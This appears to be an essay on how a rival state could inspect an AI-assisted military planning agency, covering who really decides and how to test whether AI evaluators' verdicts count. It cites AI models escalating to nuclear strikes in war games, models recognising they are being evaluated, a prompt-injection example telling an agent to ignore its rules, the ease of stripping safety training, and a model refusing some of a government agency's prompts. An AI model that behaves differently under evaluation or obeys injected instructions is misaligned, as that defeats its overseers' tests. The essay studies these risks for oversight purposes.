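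Small changes in the task also mattered a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effects, but the size of the change suggests that inspectors should ask for the prompt as well as the plans. People in the host state wrote the prompt, so, like Roosevelt's letter, it shows what somebody in authority asked for. "Find ways to stop a blockade" and "find ways to impose a blockade by June" might yield similar plans, but only the second request should worry neighbouring states.

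### What a choice from the menu adds

A choice is better evidence because it involves giving something up. Economists infer what people value from what they choose over other available options, a method called *revealed preference*.

Suppose two of the five plans on the menu stand out. Plan A would send the coastguard to occupy the reefs. The evaluators value it at 10 units and put the risk of war at 20%. Plan B, a programme of joint patrols and fishing quotas, is worth 6 units and carries a 5% risk. The officials choose B. Let L be the loss they would attach to a war, in the same units. If they maximise expected value, then

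6 − 0.05L > 10 − 0.20L

0.15L > 4

L > 26.7.

The officials gave up 4 units to avoid an extra 15 percentage points of risk of war, so they must regard a war as a loss of more than 4 / 0.15, or about 26.7 units. That is more than two and a half times what they expected to gain from the reefs.

The formula assumes that the host keeps its gains even if war breaks out. If war would wipe them out, the officials compare 0.95 × 6 − 0.05L with 0.80 × 10 − 0.20L, and the threshold falls to 15.3. Inspectors would need to know which assumption the evaluators made.

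One choice gives only a minimum for L. Suppose the next month the officials accept a plan worth 9 units with a 15% risk and turn down one worth 5 units with a 5% risk. They accepted 10 more percentage points of risk for 4 more units, so L must be below 40. Together, the two choices place L between 26.7 and 40. A year of records might narrow the range, or show that no single value of L fits all the choices. That could mean that the officials disagree, or that something outside the records is influencing them.

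A large L may mean only that the officials expect to lose a war, not that they have given up on the reefs. If the host built more ships and L fell to 20, plan A would be worth 10 − 4 = 6 and plan B 6 − 1 = 5, and the same officials with the same aims would occupy the reefs. The inspecting state has measured how far its own strength deters the host, which is worth knowing but is a poor reason to reduce its patrols.

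### How the inference fails

The minimum of 26.7 holds only if plan A was really available to the officials. Someone who controls the list of plans can add one that nobody could carry out, such as one that needs ships the host does not have, just so that the officials can be seen to reject it. Rejecting such a plan does not establish a minimum.

Leaving plans off the menu misleads inspectors more subtly. Suppose L is 30, so that plan B is worth 4.5 to the officials and plan A is worth 4. If the evaluators had removed a blockade worth 30 units with a 40% risk of war, the records would make the officials look cautious, even though they would have chosen the blockade, which was worth 18 to them, had they seen it. Filtering can also make the officials look less restrained than they are. If the evaluators had removed a fisheries offer worth 5 units with no risk, the officials would have chosen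 plan B even though they would have preferred the more peaceful offer. In both cases the calculation about A and B remains correct, but inspectors can't draw a general conclusion from it about the officials' restraint. They therefore need the rejected plans as well as the menu.

The officials may also not have believed the numbers. If they privately thought that plan A carried a 50% risk of war, their choice shows only that L exceeds 4 / 0.45, or 8.9. They would have some reason to distrust an AI system's forecasts. In two of Payne's games, Google's Gemini 3 Flash cited its opponent's record of restraint and underestimated the opponent's next move, just before a nuclear strike destroyed Gemini's side. Inspectors could ask the officials to write down their own estimates before choosing, but the officials might distort them if they expected a rival to read them.

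Finally, the officials may be performing. If they know that the inspecting state will see the choice, plan B brings them an extra benefit, R, the value of looking peaceful. They now choose B whenever

L > (4 − R) / 0.15.

The minimum falls to 13.3 when R is 2 units and disappears when R is 4 units, because the officials would then choose B even if they did not mind a war at all. A government hoping for a large concession in return could easily value its image at 4 units.

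Choices made before anyone thought of showing the records to a rival do not have this problem. The 1935 testimony was informative for the same reason. Dern told Roosevelt that the officers had understood their evidence to be entirely secret and would not otherwise have spoken so freely. However, the host can choose which years of old records to offer, so an inspecting state should ask for a continuous run, preferably one that includes a crisis.

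### What published criteria reveal

Unlike records, criteria also apply to plans that nobody has written yet. A rule that rejects any plan in which the host fires first would, if the evaluators applied it, rule out all such attacks in future plans. Criteria can also state how the host trades gain against risk. If the evaluators subtract one unit for each percentage point of war risk, they are treating a war as a loss of 100 units. The officials' two choices implied a figure below 40. Inspectors would need both the records and the criteria to see that the officials accept risks that the published criteria would rule out.

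Patell and Guest have proposed a criterion of this kind, though not with an open agency in mind. They suggest that the United States write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specifications of American AI systems, which are documents that set out how developers intend their systems to behave. The United States has already pledged to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 statement with China. Training could make AI systems more likely to act on the same principles. Patell and Guest think that adding this passage would send a signal even if American officials could get round the specification fairly easily, and that the signal would be stronger if rules made the passage hard to remove.

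They also consider a much stronger version, in which every American system would reliably refuse to help threaten another state's survival. They are sceptical of it for several reasons:

- Developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and users keep finding ways round refusals.
- A rival would have to verify both how the known systems behave and that no powerful unknown systems exist. Anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo the usual safety training, so a check on the original version would not be enough.
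- A system that refused to plan an attack could still invent a technology that made one easier.
- Today's systems help to build their successors, so the restriction would have to carry over from each generation to the next.

The modest version is hard to apply in the maritime dispute because both states claim the reefs. An evaluator trained to respect sovereignty could approve a landing as defense of the host's own territory. Its instructions would have to name specific acts, such as landing on a disputed reef or boarding the other side's vessels. Such a rule is narrower than a principle, but inspectors can check it against a list of plans.

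The rule seems better suited to the evaluators than to the proposers. A proposer barred from writing any plan that violates another state's sovereignty could not do the red-team work that Drexler wants, and the host might fail to anticipate an attack on itself. Evaluators can reject such plans after the defenders have studied them. The drawback is that the host keeps a stock of worked-out attacks that someone could use.

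The host can publish a sovereignty rule almost as easily as the organisation chart, whatever its intentions, so a rival would learn little from the rule alone. The rival would learn more from the rule's removal, provided the host had to announce it.

### What disclosure costs the host

A host can make itself less safe by showing that it is peaceful, because a rival that knows which responses the evaluators will reject also knows which provocations may go unanswered. Suppose the inspecting state would gain 4 units from escorting its fishing fleet onto the reefs and would lose 20 from a forceful response by the host. It will hold back as long as it thinks the chance of such a response is above 4 / 20, or 20%. If it then reads that the evaluators reject every forceful response to unarmed vessels, its estimate falls to nearly zero and it sends the fleet.

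Something similar happened in Payne's simulations. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then showed it. Its opponents found it highly credible, learned that they could safely escalate against it, and won every game. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won 75% of its games. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident turned into all-out nuclear war. Its opponent had expected it to keep holding back. A record of calm months can therefore mislead the inspecting state as well as weaken the host, because neither side learns from it what the officials would do with a week left to decide.

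The host can limit this drawback by treating rules about starting a fight differently from rules about responding to one. Publishing a ban on firing first gives up little, because the host only promises not to do what it says it does not want to do, but publishing the limits on its replies gives up much more. Some response rules are still worth announcing. For example, if the rival knows that evaluators must always include a forceful option after an attack on a patrol boat, it will consider such an attack more dangerous. The separation is imperfect, because an inspecting state with enough records of rejected responses could work out the unpublished limits.

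Plans also contain military facts. German leaders learned from Rainbow Five that the United States would not be ready for a major offensive until July 1943. American Heritage recounts that Admiral Erich Raeder used that date to argue for attacking Britain and its empire before the Americans were ready, while army planners used the leaked plan to argue for defensive positions in Russia. Other countries may also read the files, so a host that opened them to one rival might have to explain them to its allies. Kilbourne's remarks, for example, were about islands belonging to Britain and France, which were friendly states.

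Inspection can also change how the inspected officials behave. After the leak of 1935, Roosevelt warned that if the committee went on printing secret testimony, officers would need his approval before giving any. A host state might react in the same way. Its officials might clear their objections in advance or discuss them off the record, so that the inspecting state would receive more documents but learn less from them.

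### Full, delayed, sampled and redacted records

These costs depend on how much the host shows and when.

| Form of disclosure | Main gain for the inspecting state | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full and immediate | It can compare every choice with everything the officials turned down | Exposes current plans and limits, and encourages officials to perform |
| Full but delayed | It sees whole menus after the host's secrets have lost some value | Gives no warning of a sudden change |
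| Random sample | It can catch frequent tampering from a small share of the files | Can easily miss a single important plan |
| Redacted | It sees how plans moved through the agency without the military details | The host may black out the evidence that matters |

The right delay depends on what the records contain. Patrol schedules may be harmless after a month, but the limits on the host's responses could stay sensitive for years. War Plan Red became public 44 years after its approval, too late to help a Canadian government worried about invasion. Even a two-year-old record may describe leaders who have since left office.

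Sampling works well against habitual cheating. If the host has falsified 10 of the month's 200 plan records and inspectors examine 20 at random, they have about a 66% chance of finding at least one false record. If it has falsified only one, the chance is 10%. A host that falsified one record every month would face about a 72% chance of discovery within a year. These figures assume that inspectors can recognise a false record and that the host cannot alter the files after learning which ones they have selected. To make any alteration detectable, the host could hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of each file at the end of the month, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. Inspectors should sample whole menus of plans as well as single plans, because a chosen plan is hard to interpret without the alternatives.

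Redaction is hardest to reconcile with revealed preference. If the host blacks out the values and risks, the inspecting state learns that the officials preferred B to A but cannot calculate L. The host could give ranges instead. If it disclosed only that A was worth 3 to 5 units more than B and carried 10 to 20 percentage points more risk, the minimum for L would lie between 15 and 50. Even that wide range would distinguish officials who fear a war from those who are nearly indifferent to one.

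For the maritime agency, a sensible bargain would be to publish immediately the rules against starting a fight, and to open a random sample of complete menus to inspection after six months, with ship numbers and response limits blacked out. The host would keep most of its military secrets. The inspecting state would still have no warning of an attack ordered last week, so it would need to keep watching the harbours.

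## Working out who can really decide

Inspectors can learn from the monthly records what verdict each role gave, but not whether the verdict made any difference. To test for real authority, they have to ask whether the host would have acted differently if a given evaluator or official had decided the other way.

Inspectors can't tell who has real power by asking whether a different verdict from one role would have changed a single decision. Suppose five evaluators can each veto a plan, and all five reject a blockade. If any one of them had approved, the other four would still have stopped it, so none of the vetoes would appear to matter. Inspectors should therefore consider many possible plans and ask how often each role's verdict would change the result. When an evaluator has rejected nothing for a year, they also have to consider whether it lacks real power or whether proposers have stopped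 sending it plans they expect it to reject.

A verdict can make a difference only under certain conditions:

- The role has the power to refuse a plan, not merely to comment on it.
- It has enough information to tell an acceptable plan from a dangerous one.
- It has time to use that information before the deadline.
- It forms its judgement independently of whoever wrote the plan.
- Nobody can dismiss, retrain or replace it for giving an unwelcome answer.
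- No bypass lets the plan go ahead without it.

An organisation chart normally covers only the power to refuse.

### Authority without information

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives an economic model of how a superior can keep the right to decide and still lose control. A subordinate suggests projects, and both investigate what they are worth. The superior finds out with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior finds out, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, she approves the subordinate's favourite, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. If neither finds out, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore decides in a share (1 − E)e of cases.

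If the superior is informed 10% of the time and the subordinate 90% of the time, the subordinate really decides 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of cases. The superior decides 10%, and the remaining 9% end without a project. If the three officials in the maritime dispute understood the plans this poorly and relied on evaluators this well informed, the officials would really make about one of 12 monthly choices and the evaluators about ten, although the officials would sign every approved plan. In about one month, nobody would choose a plan.

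How much the superior loses depends on how far the two agree. If her own favourite is worth B to her and the subordinate's favourite is worth αB on average, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

With the same probabilities, this comes to 0.83B when α is 0.9 and 0.34B when α is 0.3. An inspecting state may not mind if cautious evaluators make most of the decisions for reckless officials, but it does need to know, because the officials' views would then be a poor guide to what the host will do.

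Aghion and Tirole found that a subordinate gains real authority when the superior has too many people to supervise or too little time. She is more likely to approve a decision without examining it properly when it is urgent, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she may not examine it at all. Closer supervision has a drawback, because subordinates search less hard for good projects when their superior may overrule them. That drawback should be smaller for AI evaluators, whose effort depends more on computing time than on morale, so a host has less excuse for leaving its officials uninformed.

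The staff who run the evaluators may not want to inform the officials. In the model, a subordinate helps the superior learn more only if the superior's favourite project would, on average, give the subordinate more than a fraction e of what its own favourite would, where e is the probability that the subordinate is informed. If e is 90%, the superior's favourite must give the subordinate more than 90% as much as its own. Staff who wanted the reefs much more than the officials did would have good reason to keep their briefings short.

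Uninformed officials still have some power. If the staff have evidence that the officials can check, the officials can refuse every plan until the staff rule out the harmful ones. For example, officials who could not compare blockade plans themselves might still insist on proof that a patrol plan keeps its ships out of firing range.

Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest using questionnaires, checking whom the decisions benefit, and counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, corrected for proposals that subordinates never bother to make. They also suggest finding out whose favour people in the organisation seek. If admirals and shipbuilders lobby the office that writes the evaluators' criteria and ignore the three officials, that suggests the office has more real authority than they do. The count of overrulings can also mislead because some superiors deliberately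 let small matters pass and save their authority for important ones. A long run of approvals therefore doesn't by itself show that the officials lack real authority.

### Votes that cannot matter

Some roles have a vote but no influence, even with perfect information. From 1958 to 1972, the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, often decided by weighted voting. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes.

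Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other members in favour had exactly 11 votes between them. For 15 years its vote could not change any result, because every other member had an even number of votes, and even numbers can't add up to 11.

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) corrects this textbook version. The simple 12-vote rule applied only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission. Otherwise, a decision also needed the support of four of the six states. Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes between them, so Luxembourg could complete the majority by joining them as the fourth state. Its vote mattered in only this one of the 32 ways the other five states could vote.

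Luxembourg also had influence that the voting rules did not capture. If Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had settled their position by majority and then voted as a bloc, Luxembourg's vote would have been decisive in 18.75% of all combinations, as often as Belgium's. When France boycotted the Council in 1965, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, chaired the talks and proposed the compromise that gave every member an informal veto.

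An open agency could accidentally put an evaluator in Luxembourg's position. Suppose an objection from each of four evaluators counts for two points, an objection from the legal evaluator counts for one, and a plan fails at four points. The legal evaluator can change the outcome only if the others' objections add up to three points, which is impossible. Raising the threshold to five points relaxes the rules for most evaluators, but it makes the legal evaluator decisive whenever exactly two of the others object, which happens in six of the 16 possible combinations. A host may have good military reasons to hide the thresholds that define an acceptable plan, but inspectors need to know how many points it takes to reject one.

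### A real veto over someone else's proposals

A selector with a real veto can still end up with an outcome far from the one they want. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed this in 1978 with a model in which one side makes a single proposal and the other either accepts it or keeps things as they are.

Suppose the host's options run from 0, where the coastguard stays in port, to 1, where it occupies every reef. The official who chooses prefers regular patrols, at 0.4. If the official refuses the proposal, the coastguard stays in port, which is 0.4 away from that ideal. The official will therefore accept anything up to 0.8, which is equally far away on the other side. A proposer who wants all the reefs and knows this will propose 0.8, or slightly less to avoid a tie. The official has a real veto, but the host still goes about twice as far as the official wanted.

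Competition between proposers changes the result. If a second proposer offers 0.6, the official prefers it to 0.8. The first can win only by offering something closer to 0.4, such as 0.5, and the second must then come closer still. The official ends up with a plan near 0.4 without writing one. This is the best argument for Drexler's use of several proposers, but it holds only if the proposers really compete. If one model writes all five plans on the menu and is biased towards seizing the reefs, they may all lie between 0.8 and 1. Evaluators that remove every plan below 0.8 have the same effect.

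A short menu does little harm in itself. If 200 plans were scattered at random between 0 and 1, the closest would be about 0.0025 from the official's ideal on average. With five random plans, the average distance is about 0.08. But if the menu is slanted so that it starts at 0.8, the closest plan is 0.4 from the official's ideal. Inspectors should worry less about how many plans the evaluators remove than about whether the removed plans have something in common.

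They should also ask what happens if the officials choose nothing. Suppose the rival's fishing fleet is already on the reefs and inaction would cost the host some of its own fishing grounds. If that result is at −0.2, the official would now accept anything up to 1. Someone who could arrange such a crisis, or delay the menu until one arrived, would gain a great deal of control over the outcome without changing any of the plans. Officials can protect themselves by sending plans back for revision, as Drexler's model allows, if the proposers must respond and there is time to wait.

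### How much a choice can control

The earlier calculation in bits showed that the evaluators do about 70% of the narrowing from 200 plans to one. The same method shows how precisely the officials can steer the result. When they choose one plan from five, they supply at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of information about what they want. If they take the top-ranked plan 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, their choice supplies only about 0.7 bits on average.

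An early critic of the open agency model objected that selection contributes little, because a serious plan contains thousands of bits of detail and even choosing one plan from four billion would supply only 32 bits. The critic proposed feedback instead. The proposers would offer two plans at a time, learn which one the reader preferred, and revise. After 20 comparisons, the reader would have read only 40 plans but supplied 20 bits, as much as a single choice from about a million plans. Written objections could supply much more.

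This is a good argument for letting officials shape plans as they develop. But bits do not measure importance. A decision on whether to blockade a neighbour is a single bit, and an official who can reliably make it has more authority than one who edits patrol routes all year. Also, if developers reward proposers for winning approval, each round of feedback teaches the proposers more about what persuades the officials. Inspectors could compare successive drafts to see whether objections changed the plan or only its wording.

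By the same measure, whoever writes the goal may contribute far more than whoever chooses from the menu. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter. By that estimate, a 100-word goal supplies about 500 bits, some 200 times as much as a choice from the menu. A host's chart might not show who wrote the goal.

### The supplier of the model

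A chart is also likely to omit the company that built the AI models. For much of 2026, American courts considered how much control one such company had. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon under a policy that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, accused it of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and ordered his department to designate it a supply-chain risk.

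In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. According to its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), after delivery Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. The models did not change on their own, and Anthropic had to train a replacement to update one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests. The usage policy was a contractual promise that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

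Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, had written that Anthropic wanted an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he meant a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. The judge found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction beyond its usage policy. By the counterfactual test, the call Michael described would have given Anthropic real authority over a narrow set of uses, if the Pentagon kept to the contract, but no say in other operations.

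Suppliers have more influence before delivery, because training affects what a model recommends and what it refuses to do. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A supplier can evidently stop a customer's work unintentionally, and a model evaluating plans might reject them for reasons the host never chose.

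The government's case rested on what a supplier might do later. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported the Pentagon's claim that the company might "pull the plug" because of its ideological views. AFPI, a policy group that backed the government in court, argued that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or put conditions on access creates a risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. This argument is fair when applied to the next model, which the company could decline to supply, but it is hard to reconcile with the evidence about models already in use.

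A second case, under a different law, had the opposite result. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in September that Hegseth had stayed within his authority because weighing the risks of new technology was his responsibility. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

For an inspecting state, the dispute also shows how easily a government can escape a supplier's limits. Before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to drop its restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. He then gave his department six months to move to another supplier. Even the judge who ruled against him accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its vendors. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk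 Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer made a similar point on appeal, saying the government can decline to buy a model that does not meet its needs. A rival reassured by a supplier's ban on autonomous weapons would need to know how quickly the host could replace that supplier.

### An authority map of the maritime agency

Inspectors can combine these findings in an authority map, which lists what each role can stop, who can overrule or replace it, and who sets its criteria. The following map is an invented example for the maritime agency.

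| Role | What it can stop | Who can overrule or replace it | Who sets its criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister's office, which writes the goal | Any kind of plan that the prompt excludes | President | President |
| Proposers | Any plan that they never write | Planning office | Minister's office, through the prompt; supplier, through training |
| Evaluators | Any plan that they reject | Planning office | Planning office; supplier, through training |
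| Planning office, which runs the software and compiles the menu | Any plan that it leaves off the menu | Minister | Minister |
| Three officials | Any plan on the menu | President | President, by written order |
| Commanders at sea | Any order that they refuse or delay | Naval headquarters | Naval headquarters, through rules of engagement |
| Model supplier | Uses that its contract forbids and tasks that its model refuses | Ministry, by changing supplier | The company |

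A typical chart would show the proposers, the evaluators and the three officials, but on this map the planning office looks more powerful than any of them. It writes the evaluators' criteria, can replace an evaluator that rejects too much, and decides which five plans the officials see. If it wanted a blockade, it could show the officials five versions of one. The officials could still refuse all five, but the president could dismiss the officials.

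Such a map can start from the host's rules, but inspectors would also want the supplier's contract and the list of people allowed to change the software. They could ask each office separately who can overrule whom, and look most closely at where the answers differ. They should also ask for a second map for emergencies, when a government may shorten the chain of approval to save time. In the maritime dispute, the president and naval headquarters might then decide alone, making the first map irrelevant when the inspecting state most needed it.

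Whether a map of who decides reassures a rival depends on which roles can stop an attack and how well the rules protect those roles. A rival would be safer with an AI evaluator that rejects every first strike and that nobody can secretly replace than with three officials whom the president can fire at will, because human control does not in itself protect the rival.

### Rules that protect the power to refuse

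Patell and Guest discuss four institutional measures the United States could take to reassure its rivals. They assess the measures as signals, but each would also change who can stop which actions.

Their proposal to appoint people with records of restraint changes who gives the verdict but doesn't give it more weight. They consider it especially useful for posts that oversee secret weapons programmes, but they doubt that a record from ordinary times predicts how someone would act once AI had given the country overwhelming power. In the maritime agency, the president could undo such an appointment in an afternoon. Such appointments would be worth more if the officials had fixed terms and the president had to publish reasons for dismissing one.

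The written rules on how government may use AI fit an open agency best. Patell and Guest suggest audits, a public process for changes, and tight limits on who can use a model once someone has removed a guarantee about its behaviour. Under rules like these, the planning office could not quietly rewrite the evaluators' criteria or swap in a more lenient model. Patell and Guest think research into making models follow their specifications would add little as a signal unless the government also announced a policy of restraint, because the government has its own reasons to pay for such research.

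The third measure concerns special access programmes, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive technology. For some of these programmes, the secretary can waive normal reporting, so that only the two senior members and two staff members of each relevant congressional committee receive the details. Patell and Guest suggest barring such waivers for weapons derived from AI. They also suggest that the Pentagon promise to use these weapons only in response to aggression, and bring its head of policy into talks with rivals. Ending the waivers would inform more legislators but give them no new power to refuse. It would help an inspecting state mainly by making it harder to hide a second planning agency from the legislature.

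War powers come closest to an actual veto, but they also show how much formal and real authority can differ. The US Constitution requires Congress to approve a formal war, but presidents have often ordered limited force without asking. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report within 48 hours and to stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. Government lawyers argued that air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities", and that strikes on Syria in 2018 did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. Members of Congress have introduced several bills to strengthen its role, including in 2014, 2021 and 2023, but none became law.

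Patell and Guest want the president to consult Congress before the United States first uses force against another state. Consultation gives legislators information and a chance to object, but the president could still go ahead. A requirement for consent would pass the counterfactual test, though they think Congress is less likely to adopt it. The wording also matters. The 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. It might therefore not cover a first strike by AI-enabled weapons, which could involve no troops and be over in a day.

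The gap is wider for covert action. The president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees before an operation begins, but can limit the notice to eight senior members of Congress, or give it afterwards "in a timely fashion" with an explanation. Patell and Guest suggest replacing that phrase with a fixed deadline, and notifying more committees when an operation might amount to a use of force.

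The host in the maritime dispute could adopt a narrower law that required its parliament's consent before anyone landed on a disputed reef or boarded a foreign vessel. Because the law would name the acts, the government could not avoid it by sending drones or by finishing within a week. The law would also still apply if all three officials were dismissed. The inspecting state could read it without special access, but would still have to find out whether the government would recall the ships if parliament voted no.

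## Testing whether the AI evaluators' verdicts count

An authority map lists who should be able to stop a plan. With live access, inspectors can test whether the AI evaluators do stop any. They can submit plans that the agency should reject, reverse a verdict and run the process again, or switch an evaluator off and compare the results. Nobody seems to have published a procedure for testing a rival's planning system this way. Researchers use similar methods on their own AI systems to trace faults or learn which components are worth keeping, and an inspecting state could adapt these methods.

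| Test | What it shows | What it can miss | What the host must permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded plans | How often forbidden plans reach the menu | How the agency treats plans unlike the test plans | Entry through the proposers' usual channel |
| Verdict reversal | Whether one verdict changed the menu in one case | An evaluator whose objection duplicates another's | Saved copies of past cases, edits to verdicts and many repeat runs |
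| Removal | How much an evaluator contributes across many plans | Caution that proposers have already learned from it | A full working copy of the agency, cut off from real forces |

### Seeded plans

Suppose inspectors write a plan in which a patrol boat fires on an unarmed trawler that has ignored a radio call. The host's declared ban on firing first should rule out this plan. The inspectors also submit a nearly identical plan in which the boat only follows the trawler, because an evaluator that rejected everything would get a perfect score if it were tested only on forbidden plans.

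Inspectors need to see the evaluators' verdicts as well as the list of plans given to officials. If an evaluator rejects the first plan and the officials receive it anyway, the verdict had no effect in that case. If the evaluator approves the plan and the planning office quietly drops it, the agency passes the test even though the evaluator failed.

Now suppose that inspectors submit 60 forbidden plans and none reaches the menu. If each had a chance p of getting through, the chance of this clean result was

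(1 − p)⁶⁰.

When p is 5%, this comes to 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. A failure rate of 5% or more would produce a clean result less than one time in twenty, so inspectors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. With 300 plans and no failures, the bound falls to about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 4.9%. As a rule of thumb, the bound is three divided by the number of tests.

If one plan out of 60 gets through, the bound rises to 7.7%, and inspectors would need to test 93 plans in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 5%.

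Even a bound of 5% is weaker than it sounds. If the proposers write ten forbidden plans a month and 5% of them get through, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one reaches the menu within a year. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance is still 70%. Officials would have to choose such a plan before it did any harm, but a rival that fears even a single blockade needs more protection than the evaluators alone can give.

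A large test also takes time. The agency handles 200 plans a month, so 300 test plans in one month would overwhelm it. Inspectors could spread them over a year, at 25 a month, but the evaluators might change in that time, and the result would be an average across several systems.

The host has its own reason to limit the number of tests, because the results can reveal its secret thresholds. If inspectors can choose each plan after seeing the last result, each test can halve the range in which a threshold might lie, so ten tests can locate it to within about a thousandth of the original range. The host could slow this down by requiring inspectors to submit all their plans before seeing any results, but they would still learn something about its limits.

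### Making test plans pass for real ones

The bound of 5% applies only to plans like those in the test. If 55 of the 60 were crude attacks and five were attacks disguised as rescue missions, a test with no failures only bounds the failure rate for disguised attacks at 45%. Testing sixty versions of one plan has a similar weakness, because an evaluator that handles one correctly will probably handle the rest correctly. Inspectors should therefore agree on the dangerous kinds of plan in advance and test each kind separately, which could easily multiply the number of plans they need.

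The agency must also treat test plans like any others. Staff could send all the inspectors' plans to the strictest evaluator, or the evaluators could recognise the tests themselves. If they recognised half of the 60 plans and took special care over those, only 30 would count as real tests and the bound would rise to 9.5%. If they recognised all 60, there would be no bound. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of runs of a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from behaving differently because of it. A model that recognises a test may still behave as usual, but inspectors can't assume that it will.

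One reply is to make the tests unannounced. The two states would agree on how many tests to run each year, and inspectors would submit the test plans at times they chose, through the same channel as the proposers. The evaluators' staff would not know which plans were tests. A host would object that its officials might choose a test plan. A neutral third party could hold a list of the test plans' file numbers and check each chosen plan against it before anyone carried the plan out. This check has to come after the officials have chosen, because an earlier one could tip off the evaluators.

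The rival could also hide instructions in the text it puts into the host's planning system. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), which describes a method for tracing faults in AI agents, gives the example of a message that tells a customer-support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. To guard against this, the two sides could write a large pool of plans together and let inspectors draw from it in secret. But the host could then study the pool and learn what test plans look like.

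Another answer is to replay real past cases. A plan that the host's own proposers wrote before anyone agreed to inspections is not artificial. Inspectors can start by running the case unchanged. If the resulting menu often differs from the recorded one, the host may have given them a different agency from the one that handled the case.

A replay can differ from the original without any cheating, because commercial AI services can give different answers to the same prompt even at their most predictable setting. But Shah observed that a model running locally, one request at a time and with a fixed random seed, reproduces its output exactly. The host could run the replays that way, but even an honest replay might not match exactly if the host used a shared service for the original case.

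Past cases may include few forbidden plans, and an evaluator with a memory may have a record of how the dispute turned out. It would be best to combine the two replies by hiding seeded plans among real ones from the same month. The evaluators might still detect that someone was replaying old cases, but they could less easily identify which plans mattered to the inspectors.

### Reversing a verdict

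Suppose one evaluator rejected a plan to land on the northern reef, and the plan never reached the menu. Inspectors load a copy of the agency as it stood just before the verdict, change "reject" to "approve", and rerun everything that followed. If the landing now appears on the menu, the verdict counted. They should also take a plan that the evaluator approved and change the verdict to "reject", because the rival is safer only if a rejection can keep a plan off the menu.

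Shah repeats the run many times after each change and compares how often each outcome occurs, because single runs can differ by chance. If chance alone puts a plan on the menu half the time, two identical runs will disagree half the time. Suppose the landing reaches the menu in 4 of 40 unchanged replays and in 28 of 40 with the verdict reversed. The difference is 60 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17. Inspectors could need about 770 runs of each kind to measure a small influence to within five points, though the host would mostly be paying for computing time.

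*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of AI agents playing a social-deduction game, offers a good model for the controls. Its researchers ran 30 games, saved each one at the start of every in-game day, and replayed each day with one speaker's wording altered. They also ran two unaltered replays for every player and day. All replays of a given day used the same stored model outputs up to the first altered speech, so they could not diverge by chance before then. Inspectors could likewise reuse stored outputs up to the moment of the verdict.

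Re-running the agency from an early step can make that step appear important when it isn't, because every later step also gets another chance to turn out differently. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which making the decision again still changes the outcome. In the maritime agency, that might be when the planning office compiles the menu. If re-running only the planning office's work often brings back a rejected landing, the evaluators' rejection wasn't decisive.

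For any of these tests, the host must supply a copy of the system with simulated ships, sensors and message systems, since a replay must not send real orders. The host may also need its supplier's help. Han, Lee and Do (2026) found in *RFEval* that commercial models often have safeguards that make it difficult to edit their recorded reasoning. When the researchers pasted the edited text into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had written. A verdict that one system sends to another should be easier to change, but these problems could obstruct the test if a single model plays several roles within one transcript.

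Downstream systems might also notice the change and react to it. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that models were only slightly able to detect edits to their written reasoning, and did about as well with another model's reasoning. That is mildly encouraging for inspectors, but a reversed verdict that still carries a page of objections would be easier to spot, so inspectors should reverse the reasons too.

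### What studies of written reasoning add

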